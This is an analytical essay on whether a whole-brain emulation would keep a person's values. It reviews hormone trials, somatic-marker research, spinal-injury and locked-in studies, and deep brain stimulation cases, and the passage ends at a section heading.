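The brain makes its own dopamine and serotonin, but it also depends on signals from the rest of the body. Glands release hormones into the blood, and nerves carry signals from the heart, gut, muscles and skin. A brain running on a computer would have no sex hormones, heartbeat, hunger, pain or fatigue unless its makers simulated them. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, these signals are part of the input I, so even an exact copy of Ruth's brain could behave differently from her if it received the wrong ones.

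How much this matters depends on what the signals do. Some may have helped form Ruth's values years ago, in which case their effects should already be in her synapses, where a good scan could capture them. Her values may need other signals every day to keep working.

### Testosterone, oxytocin and dealings with strangers

Early hormone trials reported striking effects in small groups. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) gave 25 men testosterone gel on one occasion and a placebo gel on another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 with a stranger. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. The researchers defined a man's generosity as his offer minus the smallest offer he would accept himself. It averaged $2.15 on the placebo and $1.57 on testosterone, a fall of 27%. But when the men chose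 how much to give a stranger who had no say, testosterone made no clear difference. The main tests also counted 200 decisions by the same 25 men, which can make a chance result look more convincing than it is.

Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in a much larger trial, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. They gave 1,000 men a nasal dose of testosterone or a placebo. Half an hour later, the men played games that measured generosity, trust, trustworthiness, competitiveness and attitudes to risk. Testosterone had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes. In the ultimatum game, men in Zak's study had offered 45 cents less on testosterone, while those in the larger trial offered about 5 cents more. The widest range the researchers considered plausible for the larger trial's effect ran from 15 cents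 less to 26 cents more.

For the eight outcomes that measured a direct effect, the trial gives strong evidence against any effect in the predicted direction larger than 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. Even at 0.26, a randomly chosen man on testosterone would score higher than a randomly chosen man on the placebo only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the hormone had no effect. A slower effect remains possible because Zak's men, unlike those in the trial, used a skin gel and played 16 hours later.

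Trials in women point the same way. In *A randomized trial of the effect of estrogen and testosterone*, Zethraeus and colleagues (2009) gave 200 women aged 50 to 65 estrogen, testosterone or a placebo for four weeks and found no significant effect on altruism, fairness, trust or risk-taking. *Hormonal Contraceptives Do Not Impact Economic Preferences*, by Ranehill, Zethraeus and colleagues, reports another randomized trial that found no effect.

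Research on oxytocin has followed a similar course but is less settled. It relies mainly on the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to entrust to a stranger, who may return some of it. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) found that 13 of 29 people on oxytocin showed the maximum level of trust, compared with 6 of 29 on a placebo. By 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate this. The original study's senior author then joined a preregistered replication, which tested 677 men using the design described in *Oxytocin and Trust*. The team concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

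Oxytocin might still affect some people. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes a 2026 trial of 359 men who scored low on a trust questionnaire. The men given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those given the placebo. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, put the increase at 16.9% after adding 219 men from an earlier sample. The 359 men alone provide a cleaner test, because earlier data had already suggested the pattern.

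In a replication, however, Kroll and colleagues found no effect in 211 people, or in 532 after pooling their data with another study's. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. The Zurich result may well be right, since a trial of only distrustful men is more likely to detect an effect limited to such men. But another team needs to repeat it, because researchers who divide people in many ways can easily find exceptions of this kind by chance. Dolan (2026) divides men in yet another way in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*.

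Ruth's emulation would therefore probably treat strangers much as she did, even if it had somewhat too much testosterone or oxytocin. The trials are less informative about an emulation with no hormones, because they gave extra hormones to people whose bodies already produced them. They also involved strangers and small sums of money, so they could not show whether a hormone affects a mother's love for her son.

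### Months and years of different hormones

People who take gender-affirming hormones live with a large hormonal change for years. *A systematic review of psychosocial functioning changes after gender-affirming hormone therapy* (Doyle, Lewis and Barreto, 2023) covers 46 studies of transgender people. The most consistent finding was that depression and distress fell. Some people on testosterone felt both pleasant and unpleasant emotions less strongly. Several studies also found that people on testosterone expressed anger more readily in the first few months, but studies generally did not find that they felt anger more intensely.

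Changes in sexual desire mostly faded too. *Sexual Desire Changes in Transgender Individuals Upon Initiation of Hormone Treatment* (Defreyne, Elaut and colleagues, 2020) followed 766 people for three years. In trans men, desire rose during the first three months, but desire for sex with a partner was back near its starting level by the end. In trans women, desire fell at first and later rose above its starting level. If an emulation's hormones differed from the original's, its behavior in the first weeks might therefore be a poor guide to its later behavior.

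It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the hormones acting on the brain. Someone may become happier because she likes her changing body, or more anxious because strangers harass her. Of the 40 quantitative studies in the review, only 12 adjusted for body image and 2 for social stigma. A trial in Melbourne randomly assigned 62 adults to testosterone or no treatment for three months. The University of Melbourne's *Transgender adults seeking testosterone therapy have better mental health outcomes* reports less depression and suicidality among those who got the hormone. This is good evidence that treatment helped, but everyone knew who was receiving it, and relief at finally starting could explain part of the benefit.

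*Gender-affirming hormone therapy linked to shifts in personality traits* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which neuroticism fell among 34 people during at least six months on testosterone, while 24 people on feminizing hormones became more receptive to their own feelings. The study had no comparison group, and its questionnaire measured only participants' traits, not what they cared about.

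Men with prostate cancer often take drugs that cut their testosterone to very low levels, which is closer to leaving the hormone out of an emulation. One patient interviewed for *What is the nature and impact of cognitive difficulties following hormonal treatments* said, "I just don't feel like myself." *Psychological Involvement in the Journey of a Patient with Localized Prostate Cancer* cites an analysis in which the treatment made loss of sexual desire five to six times as likely. *The role of testosterone, the androgen receptor, and hypothalamic-pituitary–gonadal axis in depression* describes an early study in which 12.8% of treated men over 65 had major depression, eight times the national rate for their age, though not every study has found an increase. Cancer and its other effects can also cause depression, so comparing these men with the national rate exaggerates the hormone's role.

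A Swedish trial allows a more direct comparison between desire and moral attitudes. Its 52 participants, men with pedophilic disorder who had sought help, received either degarelix, which suppresses testosterone, or a placebo. Landgren, Olsson and colleagues report in *Effects of Testosterone Suppression on Desire, Hypersexuality, and Sexual Interest in Children* that sexual desire fell significantly within two weeks. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the men's overall scores for risk of offending fell from 7.4 to 4.4 on the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 on the placebo. But Psychiatric News' *Fast-Acting Hormone Suppressor May Help Men With Pedophilic Disorder* notes that empathy and self-control did not differ between the groups.

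The drug seems to have weakened an impulse that many of these men already wanted to be rid of, without changing how much they cared about other people. Two weeks is a short time, and a trial this small could miss a modest change in empathy. But the result fits the other studies, which found changes in desire and mood much more often than changes in what people believed was right, though few of them looked for changes in belief.

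### Pregnancy and a new attachment

Pregnancy is the best candidate for a hormonal change that helps create a value. Many women come out of it devoted to their new baby.

*Pregnancy Leads to Long-Lasting Changes in Human Brain Structure* (Hoekzema, Barba-Müller and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of 25 women before and after their first pregnancy. Compared with 20 women who did not become pregnant, the mothers lost gray matter in regions used to understand what others think and feel. First-time fathers showed no such change. Most of the mothers' loss was still visible two years after the birth. The mothers whose brains changed most tended to report the strongest attachment to their babies. Smaller volume need not mean worse function, and the mothers' memory did not measurably decline.

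*Pregnancy Entails a U-Shaped Trajectory in Human Brain Structure* (Servin-Barthet et al., 2025) followed more than 100 first-time mothers through pregnancy and the months after it. Their gray matter shrank by almost 5% and then partly recovered, and the changes tracked the rise and fall of estrogens. Women whose female partners carried the baby did not show the same pattern, which suggests that pregnancy itself caused the changes, rather than the prospect of becoming a parent.

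None of this proves that the hormones caused the love, because a new mother also spends months feeding, holding and worrying about her baby. Fathers and adoptive parents become devoted to their children without being pregnant. *Father's Brain Is Sensitive to Childcare Experiences* (Abraham et al., 2014) found that gay fathers raising infants without a mother responded strongly to them in many of the same brain regions as mothers do. Hormones may make the attachment form faster or more reliably, with much of the rest coming from time spent caring for the child.

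Whatever mix of causes produces a mother's attachment to her child, the attachment usually lasts for life, even though pregnancy hormones fall sharply within days of the birth. Ruth, for example, loved Daniel for decades after hers had fallen.

### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

A different theory holds that people need bodily feelings every time they make a difficult choice. The neurologist Antonio Damasio set it out in *Descartes' Error* (1994) and calls it the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose Ruth once lost money on a friend's business and felt sick about it. According to Damasio, her brain linked that kind of offer to that feeling. When another friend proposes a business, her brain brings back a trace of the feeling, which steers her away before she has worked through the figures. Without such feelings, she could still list the pros and cons but might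 find it hard to give them the right weight.

Damasio developed the idea partly to explain patients who reasoned well in tests but made disastrous decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, tested such patients with what became the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss:

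| | Win per card | Losses per 10 cards | Result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decks A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Decks C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Most healthy players start by favoring decks A and B, then switch to C and D. The patients kept returning to A and B, the bad decks. In a follow-up experiment in 1997, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it, but the patients did not. Damasio's team took the sweating as a sign of the bodily marker.

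Later experiments cast doubt on this reading. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) asked players more precise questions and found that most of them knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well, so they would not have needed an unconscious bodily signal to tell them. The sweating may reflect the size of the possible wins and losses rather than a warning. Tomb and colleagues (2002) found more of it before the high-stakes decks even when they rearranged the game so that those decks were the good ones.

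Even the patients' failure has another explanation. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to give up an early preference. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making*, Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. So their main difficulty may be changing their minds about a choice that used to pay.

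Damasio proposed that the brain can also re-create the pattern of a bodily state without changing the body, using an "as-if body loop", so the feeling does not have to come from the body each time. This makes his theory harder to test, but it helps the case for emulation. If Ruth's brain had learned to produce its own version of a sinking stomach, an accurate copy should be able to do the same.

### People who have lost bodily feedback or movement

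If values depended on constant feedback from the body, people who lost most of that feedback should gradually stop caring about things. A complete spinal cord injury in the neck cuts off most sensation from below the injury and much of the brain's control over the heart and sweat glands.

The psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). Many reported less intense fear and anger than before, especially those injured higher on the spinal cord. One man said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because otherwise people would take advantage of him, but he called it "a mental kind of anger". He seems to have kept his view of injustice while feeling less intense anger about it.

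Later studies did not find the same loss. *Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience* (Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher, 1988) compared people with and without spinal injuries. The injured group reported strong emotions, and many said they felt fear more intensely than before. Cobos and colleagues (2004) also found no general weakening of emotion. Hohmann's men were comparing their feelings with memories that could be years old, and a man may have fewer reasons to be angry at fifty than as a young soldier.

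Decision-making also seems to survive. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with injuries high in the spinal cord did no worse than uninjured people on the Iowa gambling task. Heims and colleagues (2004) got a similar result from patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating stop working properly. These patients barely produce the bodily changes that Damasio's theory relies on.

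This evidence weakens the claim that values need full bodily feedback, but everyone in these studies still received some. The vagus nerve runs from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. People with spinal injuries also keep feeling in their faces. Nearly all of them lost feedback as adults, so they had already had years to learn what fear feels like.

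Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. It leaves people awake and able to think, but unable to move much except their eyes. Most can still feel their bodies. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-in Syndrome Patients*, sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Yet 58% did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

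The survey probably overstates how happy patients are, because the most miserable may not have joined an association or replied, and patients needed help from caregivers to answer. It also didn't cover whether their values had changed. But it shows that many people can still want things, judge their lives and decide about their own treatment when they can hardly act on the world. Unhappy patients were more often dissatisfied with their mobility, leisure activities and speech recovery. A paralyzed emulation might likewise keep its values but suffer from being unable to act on them, so giving it a way to communicate would be more urgent than giving it perfect legs.

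### Would a brain need a regulating body?

The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli think that evidence from injured people cannot show that a brain could manage alone. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), they take up an old thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a tank and feed it signals so that it has ordinary experiences. They ask what the tank would have to do:

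1. It would have to supply blood, oxygen and sugar and remove waste, adjusting the supply from moment to moment as the brain's activity changed.
2. The brain is always active, even with no input, so any signals the tank sent would have to fit what the brain was already doing.
3. The brain also helps to control the body's chemistry, heartbeat and movement, so its commands would have to change the signals that came back.
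4. A tank that did all this would be doing the work of a living body in a world.

Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain in the tank would have a substitute body. They argue that scientists cannot understand a person's experience by studying the brain alone, because brain and body continually regulate each other.

The obvious reply is that engineers can emulate the body too. Sandberg and Bostrom's design includes a body simulator, and the argument implies that this simulator must respond to the brain rather than play it a recording of heartbeats. Thompson and Cosmelli could answer that a simulated body does not have to keep itself alive. But that is the biological naturalist's doubt about whether an emulation would feel anything, and it gives little reason to expect the emulation to make different choices.

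A more practical difficulty is that brain and body can amplify each other's errors. Suppose a noise in the night causes one unit of fear directly, and each unit of fear makes the heart pound enough to add g more units. The total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g), for g less than 1.

If Ruth's g was 0.5, the noise caused two units of fear. An emulation without a heartbeat would have g = 0 and feel half as much. One whose simulated heart was too responsive, with g = 0.8, would feel five units. Real bodies have other mechanisms that calm them, and the evidence from spinal injuries suggests that g is not very large for most people. Even so, an overactive loop could make a cautious person fearful.

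A brain scan would not record the hormones in Ruth's blood or reveal her g, which depends partly on her heart. The team would need measurements of her body from before she died, such as blood tests and recordings of her heart rate under stress. An emulation with a generic body would have to adjust to it, and might mistake some of the body's reactions for its own opinions.

### Which signals would an emulation need?

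The most important signals to supply are probably the hormones that affect the whole brain, at levels close to the original's own. Testosterone and estrogen are less urgent. Richard Asher's *Myxoedematous Madness* (1949) describes 14 patients who became psychotic because they lacked thyroid hormone. Most recovered once they received it. An emulation without thyroid hormone might have all of Ruth's principles but be too confused to apply them. Supplying the hormone should be easier than copying her synapses, because its level in the blood changes slowly and a standard test can measure it. Modeling how each type of neuron responds to it would be the harder part.

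The signal that ends hunger is also necessary. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin, which tells the brain that the body has enough energy stored. Farooqi and colleagues (2007), in *Leptin Regulates Striatal Regions and Human Eating Behavior*, studied two young people who could not make leptin. They liked the look of almost any food, even just after a meal, but after seven days of leptin treatment they became more selective when full. Engineers might leave leptin out of an emulation because it does not need food. If the copied brain then responded as though it were starving, the emulation could be permanently ravenous, and the craving might crowd out much of what Ruth cared about.

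Sensations from the heart and gut probably need only a rough simulation that stays within Ruth's normal range. People manage with much weaker feedback, and a brain with decades of experience may be able to fill in some of what is missing. Leaving these signals out completely would still be risky, since nobody has lived without any bodily signals.

Pain may have done more to shape values than it does to maintain them. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) tested 12 people born unable to feel pain. They recognized pain in others' faces about as well as anyone else, but tended to underestimate injuries when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction. If people who have never felt pain can recognize it in others, an emulation that remembers a lifetime of it should be able to as well. So operators could probably spare the emulation severe pain without making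 it callous, though they should keep enough discomfort for it to notice when something is wrong.

The effect of removing fatigue is harder to judge, because no group of patients shows what years without it would do to a person's priorities. A worker who never tired would appeal to anyone paying $40,000 an hour to run an emulation, but tiredness is one of the things that makes people stop working, go home and see their families.

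Ruth's exposure to the hormones of pregnancy and puberty is mainly in the past. Researchers cannot ethically change hormones during development to test the effects, and the indirect evidence is thin. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* compared hormones at birth with the choices of about 200 people in their mid-twenties and, according to Dreber and colleagues, found no link. But any lasting effects on Ruth would already be in her brain. Her emulation would not need to go through pregnancy again to love Daniel, as long as the scan had captured the changes that pregnancy and the years of looking after him had made there.

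## What has deep brain stimulation done to patients' values?

Unlike drugs and hormones, which act on the whole brain at once, deep brain stimulation acts mainly on one small part, and doctors can turn it up, down or off. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. For Parkinson's disease they usually aim at the subthalamic nucleus, a cluster of neurons that helps hold back movement. The stimulator typically sends 130 pulses a second. Nobody knows exactly how the pulses work, but they can greatly reduce tremor, stiffness and slowness, and patients can usually take less medication.

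The current can also affect mood and motivation, because the circuits for these lie close to the one for movement. Wilt and colleagues describe the movement circuit as a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia, which include the subthalamic nucleus, and back. Similar loops for planning, emotion and self-restraint run alongside it. Within the subthalamic nucleus, the part for movement lies above the parts for thought and emotion, so an electrode placed slightly too low may stimulate all of them.

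A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, links mania after surgery mainly to electrodes in the lower, inner part of the nucleus. Doctors can treat it by reducing the current or using a contact higher up the electrode. But reducing the current can also make movement worse, according to *Programming for Stimulation-Induced Transient Nonmotor Psychiatric Symptoms*. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 22 patients whose mood rose when doctors tested one particular contact.

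These patients are unusually informative about emulation because doctors can adjust the stimulation. Turning on a stimulator changes neurons' activity but probably leaves most of their connections unchanged in the short run. If a person's values change when doctors turn the stimulator on or off, copying the connections correctly would not be enough to preserve those values.

### The man who chose mania

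*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who entered the hospital three years after receiving electrodes for advanced Parkinson's. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts, and a mood-stabilizing drug did not help. His doctors considered him unable to make his own decisions.

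Adjusting the stimulator restored the patient's normal mood and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms returned so severely that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both sound judgment and acceptable movement. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, the range of workable settings had narrowed as his disease got worse.

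The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself. He was competent to decide when the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose the ward. The hospital then had him legally committed, as he wished.

The philosopher Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares this choice to an advance directive, in which people say how they want to be treated once they can no longer decide. Unlike someone with advanced dementia, this man could recover and reconsider as soon as somebody turned the stimulator down. Glannon therefore thinks the man's doctors should have offered to turn it down later and ask him again. He also contrasts the man with Sigmund Freud, who took nothing stronger than aspirin for painful mouth cancer until near the end because he wanted to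 think clearly. The Dutch patient, when he was thinking clearly, cared more about being able to move.

His mania is strong evidence that a change in brain activity can ruin a person's judgment while leaving him able to walk, talk and spend money. It is weaker evidence that his endorsed values changed, because the published accounts describe his debts and grandiosity but not whether he still loved the same people or still thought debt was bad.

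Meier and DSa (2025) point out in *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making* that brain stimulation can take away a patient's capacity to decide, as it did here, or influence the decisions of a patient who still has that capacity. An emulation in the Dutch man's state would soon worry its operators, but they might not notice one that reasoned well and had come to want different things.

### The man who discovered Johnny Cash

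*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr. B., who seems to have changed in this less obvious way. He had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. His symptoms were extremely severe, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Six months of stimulation, combined with further therapy, reduced his symptoms to a mild level. He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

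Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and some Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When he played his favorite songs, he paced the room and felt like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to the music he had liked before.

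Mantione and colleagues think the music had not become a new obsession, because he enjoyed it, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not distressed when he couldn't listen. They suggest that the stimulation may have changed how his reward circuits responded to rhythm and tone. Another possibility is that the songs suited his new confidence, in which case the stimulation changed his taste indirectly, by relieving his illness.

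The patient's old taste returned each time the batteries ran down, which is good evidence that he needed the stimulation to keep enjoying Johnny Cash. Nobody tested this by secretly switching the device on and off, so his expectations may have played a part. The stimulation probably did not favor Cash in particular, and he might have developed a different passion if he had heard a different song on the radio.

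Mr. B. presumably still remembered the songs when the stimulator was off, but they no longer appealed to him. Liking something may therefore depend on the current state of the reward circuits as well as on what the brain has stored. If Ruth's emulation were indifferent to music she had loved, the scan might still have captured her brain's connections correctly, and the problem might be the emulation's settings.

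A change in musical taste is far less serious than a mother losing her love for her son. Doctors also tend to publish cases because they are unusual, so studies of ordinary patients give a better idea of what typically happens.

### What happens to most patients

In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The answers included kindness, humor, integrity and mental sharpness. Each patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and again 6 and 12 months later. By the patients' own ratings, 23 of the 49 who completed the study had gained noticeably in at least one characteristic by 6 months, and 4 had declined. By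 the care partners' ratings, 21 had gained and 4 had declined.

The patients reported 38 noticeable gains and only 5 losses, whereas random errors in the ratings would have produced roughly as many losses as gains. Something evidently improved how patients felt about themselves, but it may not have been the stimulation, because the study had no control group. Patients might also have felt better because they were relieved that the operation was over or because their drugs had changed. The gains were unrelated to how much patients' movement improved, which makes better movement a less likely explanation.

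The ratings also measure how far patients lived up to certain values, not whether they still held them. A man who rates himself kinder after surgery may care about kindness exactly as much as he did before.

An earlier study by an overlapping team came closer to measuring values. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) report that patients ranked the symptoms they wanted to control and the things they wanted to do, such as working or going to a grandson's football games. Within three months, most had changed both rankings. Changes in the symptom rankings were associated with improvements in those symptoms, since patients whose tremor had stopped naturally began to worry about something else. Changes in the activity rankings were subtler and unrelated to how much patients had benefited. Patients still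 wanted to work, be useful and spend time with their families.

Kubu and colleagues conclude that stimulation did not change what these patients valued most. This is encouraging, but the lack of a link between changes in values and motor benefit does not prove that conclusion. If current had reached the circuits for motivation, it could have changed a patient's goals whether or not it also helped him walk.

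Results from Oslo were less favorable. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) gave 40 patients personality questionnaires before surgery and three months after. In the 31 with enough answers to compare, persistence fell, meaning they gave up more easily when frustrated. So did self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and a sense of connection to something larger than oneself. Seventeen relatives also reported that the patients were thinking ahead less. The patients did not report this, although the two sets of ratings did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

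Pham and colleagues made at least 17 before-and-after comparisons and found 3 significant changes. At the usual 5% threshold, they could expect about one by chance (17 × 0.05 = 0.85), so the results are suggestive but could include a false positive. The patients' average dose of dopamine drugs had also fallen by almost half. Pham and colleagues argue that lower doses should have made patients less impulsive, so the stimulation is the likelier cause of the reported lack of forethought. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for the fall in persistence, which the lower doses could have caused, since cutting these drugs can make people apathetic.

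### Why two recent studies disagree

Two studies seem to disagree about whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 patients with deep brain stimulation, 15 who received a dopamine drug through a pump, and a close relative of each. Twelve of the 17 stimulation patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their relatives said the patients had become more neurotic. Ten of the 15 pump patients said they had become less conscientious. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had stimulation and drugs with 23 who had only drugs and 23 healthy people, and concluded that stimulation had no significant effect on personality.

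Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked. Scharfenort and colleagues had no ratings from before treatment, so they asked people to look back and say whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They added up the answers for each trait and counted any total other than zero as a change. A patient who reported a decrease in one of the eight characteristics for extraversion, and no change in the others, would count as less extraverted. This method can show that many people noticed some change, but not that the change was large.

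The results themselves are also closer than the conclusions suggest. Arten and Hamdan's stimulation group scored lower on extraversion than both other groups:

| Group | Average years with Parkinson's | Average extraversion score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | – | 29.8 |
| Drugs only | 8.7 | 27.6 |
| Stimulation and drugs | 17 | 23.0 |

The two groups of patients differed by 4.6 points, which was statistically significant. But the stimulation group had been ill for about twice as long, and Parkinson's itself may make people more withdrawn. The drugs-only group scored 2.2 points below the healthy group after 8.7 years of illness, or about 0.25 points per year. At that rate, the stimulation group's extra 8.3 years of illness would lower its score by roughly 2.1 points, a little under half of the gap. The stimulation, the group's worse depression, and differences between patients who have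 surgery and those who do not might each account for some of the rest.

A slow decline of this kind would amount to less than a tenth of a point over the three months of Pham's study, too little for anyone to detect. But the stimulation patients in Scharfenort's survey had typically had their electrodes for four years, so they might well have noticed the decline and attributed it to the operation.

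Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. With 23 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so finding no difference in the other traits does not rule out moderate ones. The best design would randomly assign patients to immediate or delayed surgery and test both groups at the same times, but Wilt and colleagues found only one randomized trial that had measured personality.

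### Experiments on risk and impatience

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of stimulation from those of disease by testing patients with the stimulator on and off. One common measure is how much less a reward is worth to someone who has to wait for it. If A is the amount, T the delay in months and k the person's impatience, its value now is often close to

V = A / (1 + kT).

With k = 0.1, a promise of €20 in six months is worth €12.50 today, so the person would turn down an immediate €10. With k = 0.2, it is worth about €9.09, so the person would take the €10.

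Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, gave 40 Parkinson's patients choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and paid out one of the choices for real. Half the patients had their stimulators on and half had them off, and half of each group had taken their medication. Stimulation clearly improved movement but made no detectable difference to impatience. With only ten patients in each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

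Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, got a different result from 12 people with OCD. The patients' electrodes were in the part of the subthalamic nucleus that deals with thought and emotion, rather than the part for movement. Each patient was tested with the stimulator on and off on successive days, without knowing which was which. With it on, they were less willing to wait for money. They also drew fewer beads before deciding which of two jars the beads came from, about 10.7 compared with 12.6 when the stimulator was off.

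Healthy people drew only about 5.5 beads, so the stimulation made these patients more impulsive but also slightly closer to healthy people. Someone who checks the stove 20 times a day may welcome such a change. The results only just reached statistical significance and came from very few people. They fit the idea that an electrode's exact position matters, although the two experiments also involved different illnesses.

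Brief stimulation may even make patients more cautious. In *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* (Patel, Herrington and colleagues, 2018), 13 Parkinson's patients bet $5 or $20 that their card would beat the computer's. With a middle card, they were equally likely to win or lose, so the larger bet added risk without improving the average result. Patients made the larger bet 48% of the time without stimulation and 33% of the time after a one-second burst just before they chose. A burst earlier in the round made no difference.

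The results for individuals are less clear. Of the 11 patients for whom Patel and colleagues list separate figures, 7 became more cautious, 3 became bolder and 1 did not change. The simple average of these figures falls only from 47% to 42%. The patient who had most often bet high became more cautious, and the one who had least often bet high became bolder. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because extreme scores are usually less extreme when measured again.

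These experiments make it hard to predict what a small error in this circuit would do to an emulation, since the effect may depend on the exact place, the timing and the person. They give no reason to expect that the error would always make the emulation reckless. Everyday behavior is also hard to interpret. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, found that impulse control disorders became less common after surgery in most studies. But after surgery patients also take less of the medication that causes these disorders, and experiments that avoid this problem by switching the stimulator on and off have mixed results.

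### Have ethicists exaggerated the problem?

Many ethicists have warned that deep brain stimulation can change a patient's personality or identity. In 2018, Gilbert and colleagues argued that these warnings went far beyond the evidence. According to Kubu and colleagues, Gilbert's team found that only 21 of 64 papers had identified personality changes after stimulation, and only 8 of those 21 offered significant evidence.

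Kubu and colleagues largely agree, and worry that exaggerated fears could hold back research that would help patients. They argue that many reported changes are side effects that doctors can correct, rather than lasting changes in personality. One of Gilbert's patients said, "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", but she also knew that staff had turned up her stimulator that day and could turn it down again.

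Other writers remain concerned. Zawadzki's *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021) still treats stimulation as a threat to patients' identity, authenticity and autonomy. Richter's *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) criticizes another ethicist for basing her conclusions on a single patient's testimony, but takes seriously patients' reports of feeling like a robot or "an electric doll". Leentjens and colleagues take a middle position. They point out that people also have to revise their life stories after a divorce or the death of a spouse, and they judge a change from stimulation by whether patients find it disruptive or liberating.

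The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gilbert's count suggests large personality changes are not typical, while the case reports show they can happen. Even if one patient in 50 became as manic as the Dutch man, a study of 49 patients would have about a 37% chance of including no such patient (0.98^49 ≈ 0.37). Most of the research also measured personality traits rather than the values patients endorsed.

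It matters a great deal to a patient that a doctor can reverse a side effect. But even a reversible change is evidence that the wrong pattern of activity can alter what someone wants, which is relevant to emulation.

### How far the comparison with emulation goes

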